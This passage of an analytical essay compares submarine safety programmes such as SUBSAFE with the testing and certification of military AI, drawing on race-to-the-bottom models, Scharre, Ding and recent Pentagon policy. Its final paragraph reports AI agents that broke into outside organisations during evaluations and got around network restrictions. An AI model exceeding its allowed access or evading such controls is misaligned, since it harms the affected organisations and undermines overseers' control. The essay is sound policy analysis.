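where *X* is what it spends on safety, *A* and α describe how productive that spending is, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Thresher illustrates a high θ. Nearly doubling its test depth made every pipe joint more dangerous and the ballast blow weaker, so the same safety effort achieved less.

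A competitor with a large enough cost advantage can win and still spend heavily on safety. If its advantage is small, it may put the extra resources into performance instead, because its rival still has a chance. Helping the weaker side catch up can start a race to the bottom when θ is high.

The American decision of 1963 fits the idea that a large lead lets a navy spend more on safety. The 1980s fit it less well. The Navy's advantage in quietness was shrinking, and Jensen and colleagues' argument suggests the Navy would therefore spend less on safety, but it tightened SUBSAFE instead.

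In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), who is ahead makes no difference to how reckless the players are. Each player chooses how far to restrain its technology, and less restraint makes it more likely to win. If the least restrained player goes too far, everyone suffers the catastrophe. A player that is more careful than the others therefore lowers its chance of winning without making itself any safer. All the players end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win.

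The two navies ended up with unequal safety standards, probably because a submarine accident mostly hurts the navy that has it. All three models assume a disaster that hurts every competitor. American crews were no worse off when K-19 lost its cooling water, and when an American yard found a bad joint, the submarine's crew was safer whatever the Soviet yards were doing. Since a navy gets most of the benefit of its own caution, these models probably overstate how strongly a rival pushed it toward recklessness.

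### An illustrative example

Suppose that a safety program cuts a navy's expected accident losses by 9 units but delays a submarine. A clear leader would lose 2 units of military advantage from the delay, because it would still be ahead. A close rival would lose 15, because the other side could overtake it. In the earlier inequality, *g* > *p* × *L*, the 9 is *p* × *L* and the 2 or 15 is *g*. These numbers are only illustrative.

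Now suppose that accidents also destroy fighting strength, and that this doubles the benefit of the program to 18:

| Navy | What an accident costs | Benefit | Cost | Net | Adopts the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | Lives and ships | 9 | 2 | +7 | Yes |
| Close rival | Lives and ships | 9 | 15 | −6 | No |
| Clear leader | Fighting strength as well | 18 | 2 | +16 | Yes |
| Close rival | Fighting strength as well | 18 | 15 | +3 | Yes |

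If the benefit is 9, only the leader adopts the program. This resembles the early 1960s, when the US Navy, which was ahead, created SUBSAFE and the Soviet navy, which was trying to catch up, sent K-19 to sea without backup cooling.

With a benefit of 18, both adopt it, which better explains why the US Navy added controls in 1985 and 1986, when its rival was much closer behind. The larger benefit is also realistic, since the depth limits and the late deliveries both followed from the loss of Thresher. Some of the burden that seems to come from SUBSAFE therefore came from the sinking, and the Navy might have avoided part of it by inspecting pipe joints properly in 1962.

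Portsmouth's decision that year to stop testing makes sense only if the people in charge saw almost no risk in the joints. It fits neither value, because a navy that was ahead should have finished the inspection.

The depth limit had already made Scorpion somewhat safer. If the limit supplied 6 of the 9 units of safety, finishing the SUBSAFE work would have added only 3, and a navy short of submarines could reasonably have delayed that work. But this reasoning depends on how much safety the limit provided, and the Navy was relying on the limit for a boat whose ultrasonic tests it had cancelled.

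The Soviet record is hard to reconcile with a benefit of 18. By the 1980s, accidents had ruined reactors and sunk submarines, so the Soviet navy had good reason to consider the fighting strength it could lose, yet K-429's commanders still sent it to sea unfit. The example treats each navy as a single decision-maker that bears all the consequences of an accident. But Suvorov's superiors had an exercise to carry out, and when K-429 sank, it was Suvorov who went to prison.

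## Whether the case applies to military AI

Some writers on military software admire SUBSAFE. A contributor to the U.S. Naval Institute's blog compares the Navy's move to connected digital systems with its earlier adoption of nuclear power, and calls it imperative to learn from Thresher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Why We Study Accidents* treats SUBSAFE as the kind of program that complex military systems need. But SUBSAFE was designed to keep seawater out of a hull, and may not suit weapons that depend on software. Paul Scharre, who warned of a race to the bottom in military AI, has also written one of the fullest comparisons with submarines.

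### Scharre's two uses of the submarines

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) asks whether a military could use autonomous weapons safely. He compares two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads before anyone can step in. The other theory holds that high-reliability organizations can largely avoid such accidents. Scharre calls SUBSAFE a "shining example" of what these organizations can achieve, and thinks its record should be impossible if Perrow is right. He relies on Sullivan's loss figures, which exaggerate how much the program itself achieved.

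Scharre also describes how the US Navy runs Aegis, the computer system that links a warship's radar to its missiles, partly on lessons from SUBSAFE. The captain approves rules in advance for which threats Aegis may fire at, and the crew tests those rules in each new region with the weapons disabled. No missile can launch until somebody turns a physical key. In a simulation Scharre watched, the sailors turned the key back as soon as the missile had launched, even in the most automatic mode.

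He doubts that this would work for fully autonomous weapons in war. Aegis crews learn from daily operation, but war is rare and unlike training. An enemy will also look for ways to fool the weapon, and once it is operating on its own, the people who make an organization reliable are no longer there to correct it. Submarines avoid most of these difficulties because the pressure at 1,000 feet is the same in war as in peace, and the sea, unlike an enemy, does not adapt to the Navy's safety improvements.

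Three years later, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre used submarines to make the more pessimistic point that other militaries may manage accident risk worse than the American military does, as the higher accident rate of Soviet and Russian submarines suggests. He cites only two press articles for this, though Ølgaard's survey supports him on severe accidents.

His better evidence of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. As at Portsmouth in 1962, there is good documentation of the haste but little that connects it to a foreign rival.

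Scharre's two positions are compatible because he thinks only a few military communities meet the conditions for high reliability. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who reviewed the US Army's Patriot air defense system, told him the Army was too sloppy to insist on the necessary rigor. Commanders had a reason to keep training easy because the Army judged them by how many trained crews they had ready.

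### Ding's objection

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that both theories examine how a military uses its equipment and neglect how contractors designed it. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage. American defense software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test. Users don't try the software until near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

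He examines four cases:

| Case | What happened | What Ding emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An Aegis warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, though an engineer had pushed for this |
| Patriot, 2003 | US batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War, killing three | The trouble telling friend from foe had already come up in exercises |
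| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The destroyer hit a tanker, killing ten sailors | The touch-screen steering was confusing, and its developers had not consulted the Navy's experts on equipment design |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Planning software helped the Air Force fly out more than 120,000 people | Programmers had worked closely with users, and made several fixes within 12 hours when the software struggled |

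Ding chose accidents that other scholars had explained with the two older theories, which makes his test harder to pass. But all four cases are American, and his one success lasted 17 days and involved a scheduling tool. He also accepts that the crews made mistakes. The Vincennes crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending, even though Aegis gave them the correct altitude.

His objection applies to high-reliability theory more than to SUBSAFE, which starts with the drawings and the purchase contract. Thresher also fits his account well, because crew training would not have fixed its ballast system.

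The disagreement is sharper over the remedy. Under SUBSAFE, people must justify every departure from set requirements, while Ding thinks rigid early requirements make software more dangerous. He grants that a step-by-step process may suit hardware, whose failures are easier to predict, and that continual updates may not suit nuclear command and control.

### A disaster that people blame on the machine

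The Navy created SUBSAFE after a loss it could not treat as routine. Earlier warnings, such as Barbel's broken pipe, had not been enough to prompt the program. Nuclear weapons have a similar history of warnings. *Army of None* reports at least thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 that came close to nuclear use. The political scientist Scott Sagan expected high-reliability theory to explain the American arsenal's apparent safety, but after studying it he reluctantly came to agree with Perrow.

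Software has already contributed to deadly military accidents, but investigators can usually find a person to blame. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the Pentagon's 153-page report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis system. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held none of the software's developers responsible.

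These accidents led to reforms. The Navy promised to put physical throttles back on its ships, and the Aegis community changed its procedures and software after Vincennes. Hawley describes its leaders as "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat. But according to Ding, the services largely kept their way of buying software, which he considers the root of the problem.

The three accidents are only precedents for a military AI disaster, because none of the systems involved learned from data as current AI does. In wartime, it might be hard to tell that AI had caused a disaster. If an AI system helps choose a target and the missile hits a wedding, the cause could be the software, old intelligence or a bad order, and the evidence may be secret. Military AI therefore meets this condition only in part, because a terrible accident is possible but people may not agree that the AI caused it.

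### Who gets hurt

A submarine that floods kills its own crew. Thresher's dead included shipyard staff, so some of the people responsible for the repairs shared the risk. Engineers who train a targeting model are not normally in physical danger if it fails.

Autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they need no crew. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) recommends uncrewed vessels partly because losing one means losing fewer lives and less money. An article from NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, warns that states may be more willing to use force when they expect fewer losses among their own troops. In the inequality *g* > *p* × *L*, removing the crew lowers *L*, so skipping a test is worthwhile more often. Neither article examines whether militaries test uncrewed systems less, so that conclusion is an inference from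 incentives.

Some AI failures could still badly harm the military responsible. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016), Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in recognizing targets, the Harpy would have more chances to find a wrong one. A reusable drone with several missiles could do still more damage. Identical weapons run identical software, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake at once, and Scharre worries that this could kill large numbers of friendly troops.

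The accidents all led to changes, whether or not they killed people on the side responsible. McCain's own sailors died, and the Patriots killed American and allied airmen, but everyone killed by Vincennes was aboard a foreign airliner. A military AI accident could kill the military's own people when the AI steers a crewed ship or defends troops, but often would not when an uncrewed weapon attacks people far away.

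### What an inspector can check

Ordinary software is harder to check than a weld, which an inspector can X-ray, because there is so much of it. Scharre puts the F-35 fighter's software at 24 million lines of code, and the error rate for some of the most rigorously tested software at 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines. At that rate, an F-35 would have between 2,400 and 12,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but in 2007 the computers on a group of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, and the pilots had to follow their refueling tankers home.

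AI that learns from data is harder still to inspect, because its behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2017 that nobody could know how such a network would respond to every possible input. By then, researchers had made image-recognition networks identify meaningless patterns as animals with more than 99 percent confidence. Those networks were older, but the problem persists. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the safeguards developers add after trying to provoke harmful outputs have repeatedly proved brittle. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

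A military can test what it cannot inspect, but the numbers grow quickly. If a system passes *n* independent trials without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about

3 / *n*.

The strictest safety level that Khlaaf and Myers West cite allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses. Showing that a system meets it would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A system that met it could still fail 100 times in a million uses. That matters for a system like Patriot, which by the Pentagon's estimate had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft during the Iraq invasion.

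The calculation also holds only if war resembles the trials. An enemy who discovers one way to fool the system will keep using it, and the failure rate from the trials will no longer apply, a problem that a pressure test on a pipe does not have.

A correction to software can reach every copy, whereas the Navy had to examine pipes boat by boat after Thresher sank. But the original software fault would also have been in every copy.

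A certification program could instead focus on the hardware around the AI. The Aegis key cuts off the voltage that fires the missile, so an inspector can check it without understanding the software. Like the SUBSAFE boundary, the program's scope could be narrow, covering only what people need to stop a weapon. This would help on a ship with a crew, but it would do little for a drone that has lost contact with its operators, and some militaries want autonomous drones for that situation.

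### How fast the design changes

American submarine designs changed slowly, and SUBSAFE requires a shipyard to open a new record before cutting into a certified pipe. Kabul's programmers could hardly have fixed their planning tool in 12 hours under such rules.

Ding would count the faster method as safer, since users can report a hazard while developers can still remove it. This is convincing for a scheduling tool, whose users quickly notice if a fix has failed, but less so for a weapon that may not face a real enemy for years. Retraining a neural network can also change its behavior on tasks nobody meant to affect, so a certificate for last month's version may be little evidence that this month's is safe.

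In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, asked for the newest commercial models to be available to the military within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to test a model in each use, let alone to run 30,000 trials of a weapon. The Pentagon could certify one version and keep it for years, as the Navy does with a class of submarine, but it would then give up improvements that a rival might be adopting. Military AI does not currently meet this condition, and meeting it would require the kind of delay that, according to the race-to-the-bottom argument, competitors will refuse.

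### Who can refuse delivery

The US Navy was the only customer for American nuclear submarines, and it restricted how each one could operate until it was certified. The Soviet navy was also the only customer for its ships, but Party officials could make it accept ones with guns that did not fire. A sole buyer can therefore enforce standards only if someone on its side has the authority to refuse.

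The Pentagon has less control over AI development than the Navy had over submarine development. In 2021 Scharre estimated the Pentagon's 2020 spending on AI research at about $5 billion, and noted that most AI investment came from private companies. A company with millions of civilian customers can lose a military contract and keep developing its model. The Pentagon can decline to buy the model, but it cannot supervise the developer as Rickover supervised his laboratories. The Kabul software was an exception because the Air Force had its own programmers.

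The Pentagon does have formal powers. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons sets exhaustive requirements for preventing unintended attacks, according to CNAS. Officials have also urged restraint. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, said that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

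The record of using these powers is mixed. Congressional auditors reported that the Army put an earlier version of Patriot into production although tests had found major problems. Hawley told an interviewer that an insect landing on one early Patriot display could change its settings, and that the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. Ding adds that established contractors profit from the old way of working and use their ties to officials to protect it. Military AI meets this condition on paper. American submarine building arguably did too in 1962, when the Bureau of Ships had a standard for pipe joints but did not know that its own yard had stopped checking them.

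### The Pentagon's choices in 2025 and 2026

Scharre argues that rigorous testing makes AI more useful in war, and he criticizes defense leaders who describe safety as a burden America's adversaries do not carry. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise connects reliability with readiness and credibility. The same argument supports SUBSAFE, but it persuades only commanders who believe the risk is real. Hawley thinks easy exercises let the Army deceive itself about how good its Patriot crews were, much as Thresher's earlier deep dives had reassured Portsmouth.

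Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of a race with China is already lowering American standards. They begin their history with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power the public should accept. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people a year. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should supply the numbers and elected institutions should choose the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now do both, and have replaced established safety tests with general measures of what a model can do. They compare this change in testing to certifying an aircraft without asking what kind of aircraft it is.

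They apply the same criticism to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to evaluate large AI models. It assessed broad capabilities instead of safety in particular uses, and its successor was a unit designed for rapid experimentation. Their evidence consists mainly of policy documents and earlier research, so it is stronger evidence of a change in how officials and companies talk about safety than of a rise in accidents. The history they recount also weakens any general claim that races lower standards, because Starr developed his limits during the nuclear arms race. SUBSAFE would be an awkward model for them in one respect, because it avoids the numerical risk estimates they want.

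Two decisions by Hegseth make their worry more concrete. In May 2025 he ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half, because he said redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons. That office judges whether equipment works under realistic conditions and does not answer to the managers buying it, so it resembles the independent safety office that the Navy gave SUBSAFE in 1985. In a 2026 memorandum, he told the military to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned AI, which may not do quite what its users intend.

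A government that treats delay as worse than imperfect safety is reasoning as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts. The order and the memorandum do not show how many tests have been cut for any particular weapon, or whether anyone has been hurt as a result. Hegseth also has reason to be impatient, since American weapons programs are notoriously slow. But slow programs are not always careful. Scharre points out that the F-35 took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

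In 2026, two competing civilian AI companies gave a different example by slowing down after their models had entered other organizations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks after its models entered three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In September, another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company had again paused training of its most capable models. Neither company needed a treaty or deaths among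 its own staff to slow down. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, OpenAI began releasing its new model on 3 September, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.
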